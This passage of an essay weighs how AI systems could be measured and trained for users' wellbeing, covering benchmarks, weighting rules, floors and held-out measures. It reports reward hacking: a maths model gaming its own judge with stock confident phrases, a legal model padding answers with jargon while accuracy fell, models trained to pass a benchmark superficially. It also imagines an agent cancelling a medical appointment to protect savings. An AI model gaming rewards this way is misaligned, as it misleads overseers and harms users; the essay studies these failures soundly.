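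Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say their benchmark measures proxies, so a model that passes a test of supporting agency may not make its users more independent. Real people may push less than the simulated user did, or ignore good advice. The finished product may also behave differently from the tested model, because companies add instructions, memory and safeguards. Six-turn conversations are too short to show whether someone loses a skill or comes to depend on a chatbot.

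A study that connected scores to outcomes would need both a benchmark and a trial. For example, researchers could:

1. make several versions of one model that differ in a single behaviour, such as how readily they give a pupil the answer;
2. score each version on the benchmark;
3. randomly assign people to a version, or to a group without AI;
4. months later, measure the relevant outcomes, such as marks in an exam without AI, time spent with friends and life satisfaction.

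Let sⱼ be the benchmark score of version j, and yᵢⱼ the later outcome for person i, who used that version. The researchers would then estimate

yᵢⱼ = a + b·sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where a is a constant and eᵢⱼ covers everything else that affects the person. The number that matters is b, the change in the outcome for each extra point on the benchmark. If b were 0.01 for life satisfaction, raising a model's score by 20 points would raise its users' life satisfaction by 0.2 points. If b were close to zero, a developer could improve its score for years without making anyone more satisfied.

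Comparing the users of the ten models that ImpactBench has already scored would be simpler, but those models differ in many ways besides their scores. Ten models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the observed correlation between the models' scores and their users' average outcomes were 0.5, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86. Recruiting more users for each model would make the averages more precise but would not increase the number of models.

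ImpactBench leaves the relation between model behaviour and users' outcomes to future research, and calls connecting the two "the essential next step". The Turkish school experiment was a partial step, because it compared two tools built on one model. If researchers repeated it with current models and scored both tools on ImpactBench first, they could see whether the tool with the better learning score also produced better exam marks. Comparing two tools wouldn't establish a general rule, but a mismatch would be a warning that the scores may not predict outcomes.

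A benchmark may also predict one outcome but not another. ImpactBench lowers a model's score for claiming to have feelings about the user and encouraging the user to come back. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models that claimed feelings left people's emotional health unchanged on average, but made them sadder when conversations ended. A low score for this behaviour might therefore be a good sign that users will become attached without reliably predicting whether they will become depressed.

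Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers might train on the benchmark. If they did, its scores could stop predicting outcomes for users, even if that link had been well established. In one scenario, a learner wants the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, and the judge looks for an invitation to weigh up the options. A model trained to pass could add that invitation to every reply and then recommend the same course as before. Its score would rise, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with real learners to find out whether any of them had chosen better.

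## Should an AI system aim at one, the other, or both?

Suppose a company runs the long trial that benchmarks can't replace, giving three randomly chosen groups different versions of an assistant for a year. It then scores each group's average subjective and objective wellbeing from 0 to 10, using an index of health, knowledge, friendship and security for the objective score. Version A is warm and agreeable, version C nags people about check-ups and evening classes, and version B is a mix of the two.

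| Version | Subjective | Objective | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.24 |
| C | 3.5 | 9 | 6.25 | 5.61 |

No version beats another on both scores, so the choice depends on the company's rule.

| Rule | Winner | Value judgement in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest subjective score | A | Health and friendship matter only so far as they change how people feel or judge their lives |
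| Highest objective score | C | Misery doesn't matter unless it damages something on the list |
| Highest arithmetic mean | A | A point of one kind is worth a point of the other, however little of either people have |
| Highest geometric mean | B | A gain matters more on the side where people have less |
| Highest subjective score among versions with an objective score of at least 5 | B | No amount of contentment makes up for an objective score below 5, and objective gains above 5 don't count |
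| No target, but the company monitors both scores | None | People should weigh the scores case by case |

A company that dislikes both extremes might try to reach B by changing the weights in the arithmetic mean. This can't work. If w is the weight on the subjective score, the three versions get

A: 4 + 5w

B: 6.5 − 0.5w

C: 9 − 5.5w

A beats B whenever w is above about 0.45, and C beats B whenever w is below 0.5. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so B is never the best option.

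B has the highest geometric mean only because the scales start at zero. If the company had numbered the same scales from 10 to 20, A would have the highest, at 16.3 to B's 16.2. Anyone who uses a geometric mean has to decide what counts as having none of a good, which is hard for friendship and even harder for contentment.

### The case for each design, and how it fails

Maximising a subjective measure lets people judge their own lives. Joan can say that she enjoys her days without relying on anyone's list of goods, and the hermit isn't scored lower for having no friends. The design fails when a system can change how people judge their lives more easily than it can improve those lives. A company that looked only at the subjective score would see A's 9 but not the 4.

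An objective index protects people like Sen's labourer, whose contentment hides what he lacks, and outsiders can check the figures. It typically fails by producing a system like C, whose users are healthy and well informed but miserable. Many of them may also stop using C. If the company then measured only those who stayed, it would overestimate how much good C had done.

A combined target counts both objective and subjective wellbeing, but training favours whatever raises the total most easily. If a month of flattery raises a person's subjective score by 2 points, and a month of helping them make friends raises their objective score by half a point, flattery raises the arithmetic mean of the two scores four times as much.

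A floor prevents the worst of these trades. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general technique, in which developers train a model on human preferences to do as well as possible on a main objective while meeting a minimum on each of the others. Here the company would

maximise S(θ) subject to O(θ) ≥ 5

where S and O are the subjective and objective scores of a system with settings θ. The usual failure is that the system ends up exactly at the floor. If the company could also train versions part of the way between A and C, it might find one that scores 7.9 and 5, which would beat B under this rule although its users are worse off objectively. The floor should therefore be a level at which the company would be content for people to stay. It should also apply to more than the average, since an average of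 5 could mean that half the users score 8 and half score 2.

Under the last design, the company trains the assistant on something else, such as how well it does what people ask, and tracks both kinds of wellbeing. The wellbeing measures stay more trustworthy than they would as training targets, and the company doesn't have to choose a theory of wellbeing. But the training target can still lead to harm, and monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. Because some people will always defend a successful product, it helps to write down in advance which result would make the company withdraw a version.

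### Why more indicators help only so much

If a target leaves out something important, the obvious remedy is to add it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model what this achieves. A system divides limited effort among N qualities that people care about, but its developers score only K of them. The system acts as if each quality had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w if the developers score it

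(1 − λ)w if they don't

Here w is how much the quality really matters, and r is its weight in the scoring. λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the system's behaviour follows the scores rather than the developers' real aims. Wang and Huang prove that whenever K is less than N, the result is worse than the best possible, and the system neglects the unscored qualities.

Suppose an assistant has ten hours to divide among Joan's comfort, health, friendships and knowledge. All four matter equally, each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, λ is one half, and r equals w.

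| Goods scored | Hours on each scored good | Hours on each unscored good | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 5.98 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 6.14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | – | 6.32 |

Every added indicator raises the total, but the newly scored good also takes time from each good still missing from the list. A developer who adds every good except friendship should expect friendship to do worse than it did under a shorter list.

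The distortion is smaller when goods occur together, as Wang and Huang accept. A walk with a neighbour, for example, is good for both Joan's heart and her social life. A single overall score would lead to the best use of the ten hours if it weighed all four goods correctly, though Wang and Huang reject using one because it gives feedback in only one dimension. Such a score is hard to find. Life satisfaction is the nearest candidate, but it depends on standards that the system can change.

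Developers can also combine several models of human ratings instead of adding more goods to the target. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that this reduces how much an AI system exploits the models' errors, but doesn't prevent it. Retraining the model of human ratings repeatedly also helps, but in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

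An experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, suggests why. They trained a small language model on school maths problems without giving it the answers. Instead, they asked the same model whether each solution was correct and based the reward on the probability that it would reply "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

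Averaging the verdicts of four different models made training smoother but ended in the same collapse. Giving the judge the correct answers to 10 per cent of the problems kept accuracy stable, and 1 per cent worked nearly as well.

Four questionnaires about mood would resemble the four judges, because flattery could raise the scores on all of them. A few verified facts, such as marks in an unaided exam, might help more than a fifth questionnaire. The comparison is imperfect, because a maths problem has a right answer and Joan's life as a whole doesn't.

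### Keeping a measure out of training

Training keeps any change that raises the score on the target measure, even if wellbeing itself doesn't improve. It doesn't select for errors in a measure it never uses, so that measure stays informative for longer, provided that its errors don't have the same causes as the target's.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows the benefit of recording a second measure and keeping it out of the reward. Sahoo and Shenk trained a language model on legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded whether its answers were correct, but did not reward correctness. The reward climbed steadily while correctness stayed flat. On 320 separate yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7 per cent, mostly because the model reached the length limit before giving its answer, which was supposed to come last.

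The researchers also scored how lawyerly the text looked, but didn't use that score in training. It rose almost to its maximum because it used the same features as the reward. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o was a weak check for the same reason.

According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), this kind of failure doesn't show up in the metrics developers usually watch during training, only in a separate evaluation. But each time developers act on such an evaluation, some information about it leaks into the product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises treating new benchmarks as temporary.

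The leak can be fast. Suppose a harmful version has a 5 per cent chance of passing the separate test by luck, and a team keeps submitting versions until one passes. After twenty harmful versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

It would be safer for people outside the team to run the test, to limit the number of attempts, and to replace the test from time to time.

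### When nobody knows which theory is true

A company that is unsure whether wellbeing is a matter of feelings or of goods such as friendship can look for changes that are good on every theory. A version D that scored 6.5 and 7 would beat B on both counts, so looking for a D is a better use of the company's time than arguing about hedonism. But this approach doesn't help the company choose among A, B and C.

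One method is to weight each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true:

V(x) = p₁v₁(x) + p₂v₂(x)

For simplicity, let v₁ be the subjective score and v₂ the objective score. If the company is 60 per cent confident in hedonism and 40 per cent confident in an objective list, A gets 7.0, B gets 6.2 and C gets 5.7.

These numbers assume that a point is worth the same on both theories. A list theorist might think that losing one's friends is three times as serious, relative to a hedonist's points, as its score on the objective scale implies. Multiplying v₂ by 3 gives A 10.2, B 11.4 and C 12.9, which reverses the order. Neither theory includes a rate for converting its units into the other's.

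The company could rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. But then a theory on which the options barely differ has as much influence as one on which the worst option is a disaster. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers the similar problem of how a machine should act when it is uncertain which ethical theory to follow. It proposes methods based on "proportional say", which tie a theory's influence to the probability the machine assigns to it. This stops a theory from dominating just because its scores are larger, though sometimes more really is at stake under one theory than another.

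Expected value is also a weighted average, so B can't have the highest expected value at any level of confidence or rate of conversion. Someone might still choose B because it doesn't score badly on either theory. Its lower score is 6, compared with 4 for A and 3.5 for C. This is a reasonable way to choose a product for millions of people when mistakes would be hard to undo, but it depends on a judgement about risk that isn't part of either theory.

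Laukkonen and colleagues prefer not to choose one theory, because the goods in each theory support those in the others. Good character helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This is often true, and it explains why so many improvements are good on every theory. The argument is less useful in Peter's case, because he has the objective goods but not the satisfaction.

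Requiring the theories to agree also has a drawback. The more theories a company consults, the fewer changes will count as improvements under all of them. If the company waits for unanimity, Joan is left with whatever she has now.

### A proposal to optimise for flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing*, an August 2026 preprint by Ruan and Teubner of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and Bremen of the advisory firm WTW, combines several of these designs. It measures physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Each has survey questions, such as how lonely people feel, and indicators from records or behaviour, such as how many people join community groups. Ruan and colleagues want the indicators because surveys are too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly.

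Their calculation has three steps:

F = ω₁D₁ + ω₂D₂ + … + ω₆D₆

RoF = ΔF / C

R = αΠ + βF

Ruan and colleagues propose an objective for AI systems that adds flourishing to profit, engagement or output. Their measure of total flourishing combines several dimensions, with weights that add up to 1. They define "return on flourishing" as the change in total flourishing divided by the resources spent. As AI makes production abundant, they want the weight on flourishing in the objective to approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim.

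They don't rely on the total alone. Under their decision rules, an organisation should normally approve or expand an AI system only if:

1. its return on flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened otherwise;
2. no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance;
3. no group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss;
4. the result holds up under other weights, measures and time periods;
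5. it does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

In their hypothetical example, a firm introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, one unit at a time, so that units still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, financial security, contact with their team and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the rules the firm would have to redesign the system, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay.

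The thresholds are needed because F is a weighted average, so a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another. With thresholds of 5 on both scores, only B from the first example would pass. But the last rule requires a design to do at least as well as the feasible alternatives, and on any weighted average either A or C does better than B. The rule therefore works only if "feasible" excludes designs that break the earlier rules, which is probably what Ruan and colleagues intend.

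Dividing by cost causes another problem. A project that raises F by 1 point for £1 million has twice the return of one that raises it by 5 points for £10 million. If a city can afford either project but can do only one, choosing by this ratio would lead it to pick the one that does less good. The detailed formula for RoF also subtracts flourishing before the project from flourishing afterwards, which is not the comparison the first rule requires.

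The formula for R is the weakest part. Raising β to 1 doesn't make flourishing dominant unless α shrinks or the two quantities are on comparable scales. More seriously, once a system's objective includes F, the indicators of F are no longer independent evidence for the five rules. Ruan and colleagues warn, for example, that sickness absence can rise because health is worse or because access to care is better. A system trained to reduce absence might discourage ill people from staying at home.

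They say that return on flourishing should not be "an autonomous scalar objective", and that nobody has yet calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field. But they also want to build flourishing directly into objective functions. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the cautious one is better. The five rules would be a useful procedure for deciding whether to introduce a system, and an organisation could follow them without training on F.

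### Many measures, none of them a target

*We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient by the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo, comes closer to the monitoring design. Lehman and Ngo surveyed theories of wellbeing and remained unsure which was right. They decided that people could proceed despite this uncertainty, because people have always pursued good lives without a settled theory and broadly agree that things like close relationships and meaningful work are valuable.

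One proposal, called "metric federalism", is to use many imperfect measures and optimise directly for none of them. The measures would cover a model's capabilities, its behaviour, how people use it and what happens to those people. To assess autonomy, testers could check whether the model can tell how skilled someone is, whether it asks questions before giving answers, whether people use it to help with tasks they find meaningful rather than to do those tasks for them, and whether they end up feeling more capable. If a system passed the early tests and its users still felt less capable, developers would know to look for a cause those tests had missed.

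The essay is less neutral than it sounds, because it holds that people's lived experience is what ultimately matters. This is close to the view that Nozick's machine challenges. The essay also recommends training models on feedback from therapists and on short-term signs of long-term wellbeing, which would turn some measures into targets after all. Developers could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which measures to train on and which to keep out of training.

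### Does the answer depend on the system?

In van der Maden's *Designing Positive AI* (2024), a doctoral dissertation, one recommendation is to fit the model of wellbeing to the setting. Student teams applied its method to dating, nutrition and music streaming. Experts judged the designs promising, but that is not evidence that users' lives improved. The general advice still seems right, since systems differ in what people ask them to do and in how easily they can distort each measure. One reasonable set of choices would be:

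| System | Train it for | Floor | Keep out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Understanding of the subject | Pupils' stress and interest | An unaided exam in another format, months later |
| Recommender | What people say the next day was worth their time | Limits on use that people set for themselves | Life satisfaction and time with friends, in a random sample |
| Companion | Honest, considerate conversation | Time spent with other people | Satisfaction with friends and family |
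| General assistant | Doing the task correctly | Safe responses in a crisis | Unaided skills and life satisfaction |
| Agent managing someone's affairs | Carrying out the person's instructions | Savings, medication and consent to irreversible steps | Checks by someone the person trusts |

The case for an objective target is strongest for an AI tutor, because people use it to learn and a school can test the result. A minimum level of subjective wellbeing also matters, because a pupil who learns algebra but comes to hate it may never use it again.

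A recommender system has little information about people's lives, so it is poorly suited to directing them towards health or friendship. Asking users the next day at least lets someone who stayed up late say that they would rather have slept. The company can check for wider effects by keeping a random group of users on an older version and comparing them with users of the newer version after a year.

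A subjective target is most dangerous for an AI companion, because the companion can change people's moods directly and users' affection for it will bias their answers about their wellbeing. Lehman and Ngo suggest that companions could help people develop the social skills to find human company, or come with strong guarantees that they serve the user's interests. A minimum for time spent with other people would need exceptions for someone who is housebound. If users fall below the minimum, the company should review the product, and the companion should not scold them.

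Most requests to a general assistant don't call for a theory of wellbeing. When Peter wants help with a tax form, a correct tax form is best for him. If the assistant also tried to raise his life satisfaction, it might add encouragement he hadn't asked for, or steer him away from work that he finds stressful but wants to do. The assistant's effects on wellbeing come from thousands of small tasks, so the company that runs it can detect them only by following users over time.

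An agent that manages Joan's affairs can do more good and more harm than the others because it can spend her money and cancel her appointments. It should aim to follow her instructions, since it acts in her name. Floors suit it for the same reason that people limit what a trustee may do.

Checking such an agent is also harder. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, there are at least

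T + αT(T − 1)/2

things to evaluate, where α is now the share of pairs that interact. An agent with 20 tools has 39 if a tenth of the pairs interact and 210 if they all do. Its developers might test its banking and its calendar separately and still miss that it cancels a cardiology appointment to keep Joan's savings above the floor.
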